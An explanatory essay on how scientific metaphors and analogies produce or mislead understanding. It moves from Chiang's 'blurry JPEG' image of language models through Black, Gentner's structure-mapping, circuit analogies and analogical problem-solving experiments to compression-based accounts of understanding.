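# Scientific metaphor and genuine understanding of complex systems

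## Metaphor, understanding and systems that are hard to explain

Scientists often explain a complicated system by comparing it to something familiar, and philosophers and psychologists have long debated how much this helps people understand it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a good first example. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) asked *New Yorker* readers to think of ChatGPT as a blurry copy of all the text on the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by permanently discarding detail.

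Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer who also works as a technical writer, based his metaphor for language models on a photocopier's error. In 2013 workers at a German construction company noticed that a copied floor plan gave all three rooms of a house an area of 14.13 square metres, while the original gave 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42. The copy was sharp, but the machine had saved space by storing a single image for patches of the page that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as one. Chiang proposed that a language model is a compressed file of this sort, which keeps the statistical regularities of the web's text, loses most of the exact words, and fills the gaps with something plausible.

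A reader who accepts this comparison can answer questions that "ChatGPT is a large program that produces text" would have left open. If she asks for the exact wording of a web page, she should expect a paraphrase. She should also expect some answers to be false but read as smoothly as the true ones, so she will have to check them elsewhere. And she can predict that a model trained on another model's output will be worse, like a photocopy of a photocopy. Chiang said he would drop the comparison if models produced output as good as their input. A different metaphor leads to different expectations. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on the Computational Complexity blog, likened the process to making orange juice concentrate, with randomness in place of the water that is removed and added back.

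### Metaphor, analogy and what they are for

A metaphor is a way of speaking or thinking of one thing as another that it literally is not, as when Chiang's essay describes ChatGPT as an image file. An analogy is a stated likeness between two things that rests on matching relations among their parts. Chiang makes the metaphor in a phrase and then explains the analogy at length. Flusberg and Matlock (2026), in *Metaphor*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, give the usual names for the two sides. The target is the thing a speaker wants to describe, and the source is the thing whose description the speaker borrows. A mapping lists which parts and relations in the source correspond to which in the target. In Chiang's case, the lost pixels correspond to the lost wording, and the wrong room label corresponds to the invented fact.

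If the explanation works, it changes the reader's representation of the target, which is whatever stands for the system in her mind, whether a belief, an image, a rule or a model. Chiang's reader, who may have pictured a search engine that looks things up, now pictures something that rebuilds answers from the incomplete information that remains, and she expects different mistakes from it.

Many metaphors explain nothing and don't need to. In *More about metaphor*, the philosopher Max Black (1977) quotes a letter in which Virginia Woolf likens Lytton Strachey's way of weaving in every scrap of interest to a snake winding through golden rings. Woolf then wonders whether snakes do that, and hopes so. Her comparison works whether or not they do. By contrast, if photocopiers did not compress pages in the way Chiang describes, his reader would lose her reason to expect smooth errors. Black calls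 a metaphor "strong" when its maker would accept no substitute for the words and a hearer can draw many further implications from them. An explanatory metaphor needs the implications but not the exact words.

An analogy can also serve as a premise in an argument, and then more depends on it. Chiang ends by asking how much use a blurry JPEG is to people who still have the original. He used the analogy earlier to explain why ChatGPT misquotes, and here he uses it as a reason not to want ChatGPT. If people turned out to use language models for jobs that no web page does, his explanation of misquoting would still hold, but his argument would be weakened because it treats the model only as a stand-in for the web.

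### What counts as understanding

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but judging a metaphor requires some definition. A serviceable one is a grasp of how a system's parts depend on one another that lets a person answer new questions about it. Chiang illustrates how this differs from knowing isolated facts with a file of a million worked examples of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. He suggests that the best way to compress the file would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. A person who had only memorised the file would get stuck on the first problem missing from it, while one who had grasped the principles would no longer need the file.

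Understanding of this kind comes in degrees and depends on the question. A technician may know exactly why the photocopier swapped the labels but not why it jams.

The feeling of having understood, or sense of understanding, is distinct from understanding itself. When it exceeds what a person can explain or predict, it is an illusion of understanding. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes complained in 1651 of people who think they understand an absurd statement when they are only repeating the words to themselves. Metaphors seem particularly likely to produce this illusion, since a good one is short and vivid. A person can confidently repeat "a blurry JPEG of the web" without being able to say what has been blurred.

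Having the right picture in mind does not prove understanding either. Black imagines a teacher asking a child to see a six-pointed star as one triangle laid on another. The child may well picture this, but a competent teacher would still ask her whether the two triangles have the same size and shape, because for Black the test of mastery is whether the learner can work out what the new way of seeing implies.

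### Why complex systems invite metaphor

A complex system has many parts that act on one another, and nobody can tell how the whole behaves by looking at any single part. Hobbes describes this difficulty in *Of the Vertues Commonly Called Intellectual, and Their Contrary Defects*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. He considers a crowd that throws stones at people who have protected it, although one or two of its members, on their own, show no great unrest. He compares the crowd to the sea, where a man in the middle hears no sound from the water next to him but is sure that it contributes as much to the roar as any other part of the same size.

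Comparing a rioting crowd to the sea is attractive because nobody can hold ten thousand rioters in mind along with everything that passes between them, whereas most people can imagine the sea and already have some idea how its parts relate to the whole. The metaphor immediately gives them a small working representation of the crowd. Ordinary language may also lack literal words for what they want to say, which Black counts among the reasons people stretch concepts.

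But the borrowed relations may be the wrong ones. The roar of the sea is, roughly, a sum of many small noises. Hobbes carries this over to the crowd and concludes that if there is madness in the multitude, the same madness is in every particular man. That does not follow, since a man who would have stayed quiet at home may throw a stone because his neighbours are throwing stones. A crowd is complex because its members react to one another, and a metaphor based on adding up separate contributions leaves out those reactions.

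### What a neural network is

Artificial neural networks are an odd case among complex systems, because their makers can inspect every part. A neural network is a program of many simple numerical units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, f is the rule and a is the unit's output, or activation. Say the inputs are 2 and 5, the weights are 0.5 and −0.1, and the rule keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. Units are usually arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer become inputs to the next.

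A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones and correct them by training. One round goes like this:

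1. The training program feeds the network a snippet of real text, say "The cat sat on the", and holds back the next token, "mat".
2. The network computes its probabilities. Suppose "mat" gets 0.20.
3. The program computes the loss, a number that measures the error. For next-token prediction this is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the true token: −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.
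4. For each weight, an algorithm computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The probability of "mat" might rise to 0.21, which brings the loss down to about 1.56.

The model makes trillions of such predictions during training, and it may have billions or trillions of weights. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

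Even this plain account is full of old metaphors, such as "neural", "weight" and "training". Engineers have mostly stopped noticing them, and Black would say they are no longer metaphors, but they can still mislead. Quanta Magazine calls "training" something of a misnomer because, once researchers start the process, they are about as involved as a gardener watching a tomato plant grow.

A developer can print out every weight of a finished model and record every activation for any prompt. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, and adds that the numbers do not amount to an explanation. They are enough to predict the model's answer, since the developer can run the network and read off the output, but she learns only one output and must run the network again for the next question. She is not much better off than the owner of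 the million sums, except that she can generate new answers on request. She cannot say which weights mattered, or what change to the prompt would have changed the answer, without testing it.

Taking the network apart piece by piece helps less than one would hope. With many machines, a mechanic can remove a component, see what stops working and infer what the component did. But researchers who switched off part of a language model have seen other components take over its function. They have also found separate clusters of components that all do the same thing, so removing one might have no visible effect. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, editing a different place may still change what it knows about that concept. Researchers have made progress in working out some of the procedures models use to do simple arithmetic or retrieve a word from earlier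 in a sentence. However, these findings explain only particular abilities, and each required experiments in addition to the list of weights.

### From Hobbes to Black

Aristotle allowed that metaphors can help people learn, though he treated them mainly as a matter of poetry and rhetoric. Seventeenth-century philosophers were harsher. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes likened metaphors to *ignes fatui*, the marsh lights that lead travellers astray, and listed the metaphorical use of words among the abuses of speech because it deceives others. Samuel Parker, a member of the Royal Society, complained in 1666 of wanton fancies "climbing up into the Bed of Reason". John Locke similarly argued in 1689 that metaphor interferes with clear reasoning by pulling words away from their proper sense. Parker and Hobbes both used metaphors to make the charge. Hobbes also excluded metaphors "utterly" from the rigorous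 search for truth, yet granted that the understanding sometimes needs "to be opened by some apt similitude". His comparison with the roaring sea, which he introduces with an "as" and a "so", is presumably a similitude of this kind.

The logical positivists of the twentieth century, who tied a statement's meaning to the observations that could confirm it, took the distrust further. T. S. Eliot's Prufrock says he has measured out his life with coffee spoons, which no observation could confirm. In *Metaphor*, Reimer and Camp report that the positivists concluded such a sentence has no cognitive content and can only arouse feelings and images. Reimer and Camp credit Black's 1955 paper with changing the discussion. Older views treated a metaphor as a substitute for a literal sentence or as a shortened comparison, so a careful writer could do without it. Black held that a strong metaphor reorganises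 how we see its subject and sometimes conveys an insight that no other wording could.

Black called this the interaction view. In his account, the source is a system of connected implications rather than a single thing. "Every metaphor is the tip of a submerged model," he wrote. The hearer selects some of those implications and constructs parallel ones for the target, which highlights some of the target's features and hides others. Black also thought that the hearer's idea of the source changes in return. His worked example is "Marriage is a zero-sum game". Such a game is a contest between two opponents in which one can win only at the other's expense. A hearer who accepts the metaphor sees marriage as a sustained struggle in which whatever one spouse gains (power, money, satisfaction) the other loses. They will presumably notice quarrels over money and miss what the couple gain together.

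The example also counts somewhat against Black. He restates the metaphor in three sentences that he regards as literal or nearly literal, and anyone could check them against actual marriages. Black replies that the restatement loses the suggestions and attitudes that come with the image. That may be decisive for a poem, but the loss matters less for an explanation, which depends mostly on its checkable claims. Black also offers no rule for which implications a hearer will carry across. He thought there could be none, because a metaphor breaks the rules of ordinary usage and there can be no rules for breaking rules creatively.

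## How an analogy carries relations from the familiar to the unfamiliar

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed the kind of rule that Black had thought impossible. In *Structure-Mapping*, she argued that people who hear an analogy carry over the relations between things and discard most of what is true of each thing by itself. They favour relations that depend on one another.

### The steps of a mapping

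Her main example is the comparison of a hydrogen atom to the solar system. Nobody who hears it concludes that the nucleus is yellow and hot. Those are attributes of the sun, and an attribute belongs to one object. Revolving around something is a relation, because it takes two objects. There are also relations between relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* a planet to revolve. On Gentner's theory the hearer's work comes to roughly five steps, though people don't always take them in this order:

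1. The hearer represents both systems as objects with attributes and relations. She knows that the sun is hot and heavy, that it attracts the planets and that they revolve around it. Of the atom she may know only that it has a nucleus and an electron.
2. She aligns the two, so that the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to the electron.
3. She picks out the best-connected relations. The sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, and on paper these comparisons look alike. But the difference in mass helps determine which body revolves around which (if the planet were the heavier, the sun would go round it), while the difference in temperature has no bearing on the motion. So she keeps "heavier than" and drops "hotter than". Gentner calls this preference systematicity.
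4. She projects onto the atom whatever the solar system has and her picture of the atom lacks: the nucleus attracts the electron, and this makes the electron revolve.
5. She checks these projections against what else she knows or can find out about atoms.

Gentner deliberately separates the last step, checking what has been carried over, from the others. If hearers carried over only what they already found plausible, they could never learn anything surprising from an analogy. But without the check, they could accept false conclusions. Planets attract one another slightly, so a hearer might infer that the electrons in an atom do too, when in fact they repel one another.

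Physicists can write the connected system down. The gravitational force between the sun and a planet is

F = Gmm′/R²

where m and m′ are the two masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The electrical force between nucleus and electron has the same form:

F = −qq′/R²

where q and q′ are their charges, one positive and one negative. Either force drops to a quarter when the distance doubles. Here the sun's mass corresponds to the nucleus's charge. But the analogy also contains a second system, as Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, point out. This is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, and in it mass corresponds to mass. The second system explains why the lighter body does most of the moving. A student who runs the two together may well decide that the nucleus attracts the electron because it is heavy.

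Some evidence suggests that people read analogies for relations. Gentner asked participants to write out what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant, and judges classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's descriptions of the objects did not. Participants also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies they had interpreted with the most relational statements. These results do not show that the relations they carried over were true of the target.

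Systematicity concerns only how tightly relations connect, whatever they are about, so the relations a hearer carries over may be false. Gentner's example is "Heat is like water", said of a warm house in cold weather. A hearer might know that a vessel of water can have a lid and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. She will carry over the second relation because it contains a cause, and will correctly expect heat to leak from the house. But by the same rule she could carry over a well-connected falsehood, for instance that heat is a substance and the house must get lighter as heat escapes.

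### Hesse's positive, negative and neutral analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse had sorted the contents of an analogy differently in her 1960s book *Models and Analogies in Science*. One of her examples is the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. The positive analogy contains the properties that balls and gas molecules are known to share, such as motion and collision. Colour belongs to the negative analogy because molecules don't have it. The neutral analogy contains the properties of billiard balls that physicists have not yet shown molecules to have or lack.

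New predictions come from the neutral part of the analogy, because physicists already know that the positive part holds of the gas and that the negative part doesn't. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell, treating a gas as a collection of hard elastic spheres, calculated that its viscosity (its internal friction) should not depend on its density. This surprised him, since one would expect a denser gas to be more viscous. His later experiments confirmed the prediction, so it moved from the neutral part of the analogy to the positive part.

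Which parts of an analogy are neutral depends on what a person already knows. A physics teacher knows which parts of the billiard-ball model are true and which are false, but nearly all of it is neutral for her students, who can't tell from the comparison itself which parts are false.

### Water and electricity

Teachers often explain electric circuits by comparing them to plumbing. Another common comparison is to a crowd moving through corridors. The mappings, as Gentner and Gentner set them out, are these:

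| Electric circuit | Water system | Moving crowd |
|---|---|---|
| wire | pipe | wide corridor |
| battery | pump or raised reservoir | whatever urges the crowd on |
| resistor | narrow section of pipe | gate in a barrier |
| voltage | pressure difference | how hard the crowd pushes |
| current | water passing a point per second | individuals passing a point per second |
| resistance | narrowness of the pipe | narrowness of the gate |

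The relations between the parts matter more than the parts themselves. More pressure drives more water through a pipe, and a narrower pipe lets less through. If the water moves slowly and smoothly, the flow equals the pressure difference divided by the resistance to flow. The electrical counterpart is Ohm's law, I = V/R, where I is the current in amperes, V the voltage in volts and R the resistance in ohms. A 12-volt battery connected to one 6-ohm resistor therefore produces a current of 12/6 = 2 amperes.

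If a second 6-ohm resistor is added in series, behind the first, the total resistance rises to 12 ohms and the current falls to 1 ampere. In the water system, the same stream now passes through two narrow sections in turn. Each section takes up half the pressure, so only half as much water flows.

In a parallel circuit the wire divides into two branches, each with its own resistor. Each resistor has the full 12 volts across it and passes 2 amperes, so the battery delivers 4 amperes. Together the two resistors let through twice as much current as one alone, the same amount as a single 3-ohm resistor.

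Thinking of batteries as reservoirs also leads to correct predictions. Water pressure depends on the height of the water, so putting one reservoir on top of another doubles the height, the pressure and the flow. Similarly, two 12-volt batteries in series give 24 volts and drive 4 amperes through a 6-ohm resistor, twice the current from one battery. Two reservoirs side by side last longer than one, but the pressure is the same because the water is no higher. Two batteries in parallel likewise drive 2 amperes through the resistor, the same as one battery.

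A learner who uses the water analogy to predict what happens when someone cuts a wire will get the wrong answer. Water pours out of a cut pipe, but when a wire breaks, the current stops and nothing spills out.

Parallel resistors cause trouble for another reason. The water analogy holds here, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one. But many people think of a narrow pipe as an obstacle and conclude that two obstacles must reduce the flow however they are arranged. One participant whom Gentner and Gentner interviewed reasoned that the divided pipe "functions as one big pipe of some obscure description" and predicted less current. When the interviewer suggested thinking of a crowd, the participant said that twice as many people could get through two gates as through one, and reached the right answer at once.

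### Whether the source changes the answer

One interview is weak evidence that people reason from an analogy, because someone who speaks of current "flowing" may have borrowed only the word and may work out the answers in some other way. Gentner and Gentner reasoned that if people do reason from analogies, those who use different analogies should make different mistakes. People who think of current as water should do better with combinations of batteries, and people who think of it as a moving crowd should do better with combinations of resistors.

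Their first experiment used 36 high-school and college students who knew little physical science. Each student saw a simple circuit and then the four combinations (batteries or resistors, in series or in parallel), and marked whether the current and voltage would be greater than, equal to or less than in the simple one. Afterwards, the students reported how they had pictured electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed the eight who had consistently imagined moving objects and seven who had consistently imagined a fluid, after excluding any fluid users who misunderstood water itself. As predicted, students who imagined a fluid did better on batteries than on resistors, and those who imagined moving objects did better on resistors, particularly parallel ones.

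The study had only fifteen participants, which is very few. Gentner and Gentner report the crossover as significant at the 5% level, but their printed statistic, F(1,13) = 4.53, falls just short of the 4.67 cut-off for that level. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so some prior difference between the groups might explain both the choice of picture and the answers.

The second experiment addressed that problem by teaching the source of the analogy. Eighteen students learned Ohm's law with one of three models: reservoirs, pumps, or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. The crowd model again helped with parallel resistors. In 93% of their answers, students in that group judged the current to be equal to or greater than in the simple circuit, against 63% for the two water groups combined. This standard was lenient, since "equal" is wrong. On a second task, where only "greater"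 counted as correct, the crowd group still led with 71%, against 50% for pumps and 40% for reservoirs, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

The reservoir analogy did not help students understand batteries. Asked whether two parallel batteries give the same voltage as one, the reservoir group was right 40% of the time and the crowd group 64%. On the second task, the reservoir group scored 20% and the crowd group 86%. Gentner and Gentner looked for the reason in how well the students understood reservoirs and crowds themselves, which they had also tested. The reservoir group scored only 35% on questions about combining reservoirs. Many people imagine that water rushes out strongly at the source and weakens as it goes round, and they imagine current in the same way.

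The study's most useful finding is probably that people can't carry over a distinction they have never drawn in the source, however well they map. This doesn't explain every result, though. The crowd group scored just 32% on the matching questions about mice and loudspeakers, yet did best on parallel batteries, so they must have got those answers some other way, perhaps by guessing.

### Noticing that an analogy applies

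Gentner and Gentner gave their second group a source and told them to use it. Outside a laboratory, people usually have to notice for themselves that something they know bears on a new problem. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. High-intensity rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. The doctor has to find a way to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue.

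The solution is to send in weak rays from several directions at once, so that they add up only at the tumour. Before trying the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads radiating from the fortress are mined, and a large force would set off the mines but small groups would not. The general splits his army and sends small groups to converge on the fortress along different roads. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the small groups to the weak rays. The puzzle doesn't mention multiple paths, so the reader has to carry this idea over from the story.

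The table gives the share of participants who found the converging-rays solution. The hint was only that a story might help, with no explanation of how.

| Condition | No relevant story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story in front of the participant | 8% of 50 | not tested | 76% of 47 |
| Story memorised among two others | not tested | 20% of 15 | 92% of 12 |
| Story memorised alone | 10% of 10 | 41% of 17 | 76% of the same 17 |

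Pedone et al. (2001) summarise these experiments and the later ones of 1983 by saying that about 10% of people solve the puzzle without a story, about 30% solve it with one, and roughly another 50% solve it once they get the hint. Forgetting does not explain why people need the hint, since in the group that memorised three stories, participants without it recalled the one about the general just as well as those who had it.

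The mapping did not have to be perfect either. The army corresponds to the rays, but in the story the mines threaten the army, while in the puzzle the rays themselves do the damage. Participants coped with this mismatch. When Gick and Holyoak changed the general's problem so that it matched the doctor's less well, but kept the same solution, the share who solved the puzzle with a hint fell from 76% to 49%, still far above 8%.

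Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, looked for ways to help people notice an analogy. Summarising a single story helped little, even with a statement of the principle or a diagram added. Comparing two stories worked better. Readers who did so often arrived at a general outline of the solution, and those with better outlines were more likely to solve the puzzle. But the benefit is fragile. Needham and Begg (1991) cite a 1986 study by Spencer and Weisberg in which the benefit disappeared when a new experimenter handed out the puzzle in a different ink and typeface. They also cite Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), who found that three stories helped more than one only if participants had to make specific comparisons among them.

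A reader of an explanation has an easier task, because the writer effectively gives her the hint by supplying the source and saying that it applies. She has trouble later, when she meets a new case and nobody tells her that the analogy fits it.

### How mappings go wrong

When people search their memories for a source, they tend to find one that looks like the target. A doctor thinking about a tumour will sooner remember other tumours than a fortress. Gentner offered a structural explanation in 1983: things that share many attributes have many ways to call one another to mind, whereas a distant analogy shares only relations. She also suggested that a distant source is more useful once found, because there are fewer irrelevant similarities to ignore. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), a more recent survey, lists the influence of surface features among the field's main early generalisations, but adds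 that researchers later disputed them.

Even with a suitable source, a person may never work out how its parts correspond to those of the problem. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants, who had not been given the hint, rated the fortress story very helpful because it "showed a unique way to attack a problem", but did not find the solution. Another read a version in which the general learns of an unguarded road, and thought only that the doctor might need new information too. Both connections were too general to suggest a particular treatment. Stating the mapping would have helped, but textbooks often omit it.

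The opposite mistake is to carry over too much. In one experiment, participants first had to propose their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading out the rays fails because the healthy tissue on the path gets the same dose as the tumour. A good source can also keep people from thinking of other solutions. Of the participants who read no story, 28% thought of shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read about the general.

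Teachers can't avoid this by finding a perfect source, since there hardly ever is one. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss a lesson that compares a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, and the comparison leaves out how the cell regulates its genes. They still think the comparison is valuable if the teacher recognises these limits. It seems safer if the teacher also tells students about them because, as Hesse's neutral category suggests, students have no way of knowing that splitting in two belongs in the negative category.

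### Several analogies at once

Some concepts are too complicated to teach with one analogy and a warning about its limits. Spiro, Coulson and colleagues found that many medical students shared systematic misconceptions about important biomedical ideas. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) attributed some misconceptions of this kind to analogies. An analogy that helps a beginner at first can later limit her understanding if she continues to see only what it covers. Their remedy, published as a book chapter in 1989, is to teach several analogies, each chosen to correct the others.

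They developed a set of analogies for the muscle fibre, which contracts when many tiny projections on one set of protein filaments pull on a neighbouring set. A rowing crew illustrates the many small pulls, but the projections do not pull in unison as rowers do, and the fibre shortens rather than travelling like a boat. A turnbuckle illustrates the shortening. It is a frame into which two rods screw from opposite ends, so the whole gets shorter although no part does. Neither analogy covers the fibre's thickness, so the learner is also given a woven finger trap, which narrows as she stretches it.

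A student with three sources has to understand each one, remember where it stops being true, and decide which to consult for each question. Gentner and Gentner's students did not properly understand even reservoirs, and few people have thought much about turnbuckles. The effort is probably worthwhile for a future cardiologist, but a pupil who only needs to know that muscles pull and don't push would do better with one comparison. A student could understand much about circuits with two sources, using reservoirs for the batteries and gates for the resistors. The participant who changed from water to crowds did so within minutes, but only after the interviewer had said when to change.

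## How a metaphor can make a person's picture of a system simpler or more accurate

Gentner's theory explains which relations people carry over from a source, but a student could carry them over from reservoirs to batteries just as the theory predicts and still understand batteries no better. In *Understanding Metaphorical Understanding (Literally)*, Stuart and Wilkenfeld (2022) proposed judging whether a metaphor has helped mainly by what it causes people to think, and much less by how it describes the world.

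On their account, a metaphor can increase understanding in two ways. It may improve a person's set of representations by making the set simpler or more accurate. Or it may change how she tends to conceptualise a subject, which makes information about it easier for her to encode and process. The first kind of improvement is probably easier to check, because someone could compare the new representations with the old.

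*Metaphors in arts and science* (Veit and Ney, 2021) reproduces a physics textbook drawing as an example of a visual metaphor. The drawing represents differences in voltage around a circuit as differences in height, which a tiny stick figure has to climb. Suppose the circuit is a single loop with a 9-volt battery, a 2-ohm resistor and a 1-ohm resistor. The current is 3 amperes, so the voltage drops by 6 volts across one resistor and 3 volts across the other. A student could memorise the battery's voltage and the two drops as three separate facts. But if she thinks of the circuit as a hilly walk, she knows that anyone who returns to the starting point has gone down as far as they went up. The drops must therefore add up to 9 volts, and she can work out any one of the three numbers from the other two. The same rule covers every other loop of batteries and resistors she will meet, so she needs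 fewer representations to understand them.

Her picture may also have become more accurate. If she used to believe that the voltage stays at 9 volts all the way round, she now has to give that up, because a walker who stayed at the top of the hill would never get back to the start.

A metaphor can bring one of these gains without the other. Chiang's reader replaced her picture of a search engine with one that was about as complicated but led to better predictions. In immunology, a common metaphor can give people a picture that is simpler but wrong on a point that matters to patients. Scientists have long described the immune system as an army defending a fortress against invaders. According to the article *Understanding immunity*, these war metaphors help people organise what would otherwise be a mess of individual facts, but they also suggest that the defences should be as strong as possible.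 A person who accepts this will be puzzled by allergies and autoimmune diseases, in which the immune response itself does the damage.

A short phrase can also stand for a large set of representations. Veit and Ney point out that "Big Bang" is quicker to say than a description of the universe expanding from an extremely hot and dense state. A cosmologist who uses the phrase still needs to know just as much physics. A layperson who imagines a loud explosion has a small but inaccurate representation.

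### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that having a smaller set of representations is part of understanding itself. In his view, to understand something is to have compressed the information about it into a form that a mind can use.

He starts from his experience of teaching logic. Students who have just crammed for an exam could perhaps recite more facts about logic than he could, including a derivation of twenty or thirty steps. He has never memorised that derivation and doesn't need to, because he can rebuild it from some basic facts and rules he remembers. The crammers are more like the person who had only memorised Chiang's million sums.

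Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can use an accurate and more compact representation to generate more of the kind of information that is useful there. He gives an example from writing his paper, when he could not remember who Archduke Franz Ferdinand was or who had assassinated him. But he remembered that the killing started the First World War, and from this he correctly inferred that the assassins were probably foreigners and that the archduke was important enough for his death to cause an international incident.

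His larger example is Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Someone who remembers a few principles of supply and demand can say what will happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, even if she knows little about how the economy is organised. Wilkenfeld stresses that most of Smith's ideas had been around for years, so people gained understanding from a new description of things they already knew. A metaphor also adds no new observations of its target, so if it helps, it must do so by redescribing the target.

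Wilkenfeld puts Smith's "invisible hand" in a heading but analyses the economics, not the phrase. The phrase is a poor description because it suggests that somebody is steering, when Smith's point was that nobody has to. By Stuart and Wilkenfeld's standard, it could still be a good metaphor if it leads a reader to conclude that buyers and sellers can produce an orderly result without a planner. It is less useful to a reader who remembers only that markets work. Smith saw that his principles would lead to monopolies, and Wilkenfeld complains that politicians who otherwise share Smith's views typically overlook this.

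For Wilkenfeld, compression helps understanding only when a person can unpack it. A computer can shorten a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, but hardly anyone could reconstruct the proof from the resulting file. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single connective called the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". "Not A" then becomes "not both A and A", and "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". This system has fewer basic parts, but the philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that it is much less conducive to understanding. Wilkenfeld agrees, and says that most people could only memorise it.

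### The length of a description

Wilkenfeld borrows his measure of compression from minimum description length, a method statisticians use to choose between hypotheses. Any regularity in a set of data makes it possible to describe the data with fewer symbols, and the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest full description:

total length = bits for the rule + bits for its errors

A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so 10 bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. Take an invented case in which a student measures the current in 100 circuits with a meter that shows whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. She has a sheet listing the batteries and resistors in each circuit, so that information costs her nothing. She can store the readings in three ways:

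| Way of storing the readings | Bits for the rule | Bits for readings or errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| each reading singly | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| rule from a good metaphor | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| rule from a catchy but wrong metaphor | 30 | 1,100 | 1,130 |

Storing each of the 100 readings separately takes 10 bits per reading. The good metaphor might be water in pipes. Its rule takes 50 bits to state, and its predictions are so close that the only corrections needed are −1, 0, +1 and +2, which take 2 bits per reading. In the catchy metaphor, a resistor is a booster that speeds up the current. Its rule takes only 30 bits, but it predicts high readings where the true ones are low, and vice versa. A correction can now be anything from −1,023 to +1,023, and distinguishing those 2,047 possibilities takes 11 bits per reading.

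The booster metaphor has the shortest rule, but it leaves the student worse off than she would be with her list alone. The bits used for corrections stand for the exceptions she has to memorise, or the wrong answers she gives if she hasn't memorised them.

A more complicated picture is worth having if it lowers the sum. Suppose the student adds to the water metaphor a warning that some resistors let less current through when they get hot. The warning adds 20 bits to the picture but halves each correction to 1 bit, so the total falls from 250 to 70 + 100 = 170. If it had saved only 10 bits of corrections, she would have done better without it.

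Wilkenfeld thinks the main benefit of compression is that it prevents overfitting, which means treating random noise in the data as part of the pattern. He shows a graph of 22 points that lie roughly along a quadratic curve. A quadratic has 3 coefficients, while a tenth-degree polynomial has 11 and can bend to fit the measurement errors. The quadratic curve with some allowance for error will usually predict the next point better. But he concedes that if someone wanted to know only those 22 points and to record each one's exact error, the tenth-degree curve would be more compact and, on his account, would give her more understanding of them.

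People can also overfit metaphors. Someone might defend the water analogy for electricity after each failure by adding that the pipe seals itself when cut, or that the water is electrically charged. Eventually the "water" no longer behaves like anything she knows, and she has to look up what the next circuit does before she can say what the water would do.

### Whether a false sentence can give understanding

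Metaphors such as "time flows" and "the genome is a blueprint" are literally false. According to *Historical Dismissal and Neglect of Metaphor by Science and Philosophy*, this is the main reason scientists and philosophers of science were so critical of metaphor until recently. The objection is that understanding must be true to its object, or "factive", as some philosophers put it, so a false sentence cannot provide it. This view has some appeal. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from anything on fire. They could answer many questions with this theory, but it is at least odd to say that they understood combustion.

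The philosopher Catherine Elgin rejects the demand for truth. She calls some statements "felicitous falsehoods", because they are inaccurate in ways that do no harm to their purpose and they draw attention to features that the target really has. One of her examples is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. The law would be exactly right only if molecules took up no room and did not attract one another. Real molecules do both, but in a thin gas they are so far apart that it hardly matters. By ignoring these complications, a student can see that the pressure depends on the amount of gas and its temperature, whatever the gas is made of. When the gas is strongly compressed, the molecules are close together and the falsehood stops being felicitous.

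*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of falsehood with a thought experiment. Two programs predict the distance d that an object falls in a time t. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and answers 83% of the test questions correctly. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air friction and answers only 76% correctly. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer if its table covers only whole seconds. Chen and colleagues do not say which program understands better, because that depends on one's account of understanding. On the compression view, EQUATION should do better wherever people need answers for new cases. Elgin could add that ignoring air friction is felicitous for a dropped stone but not for a feather.

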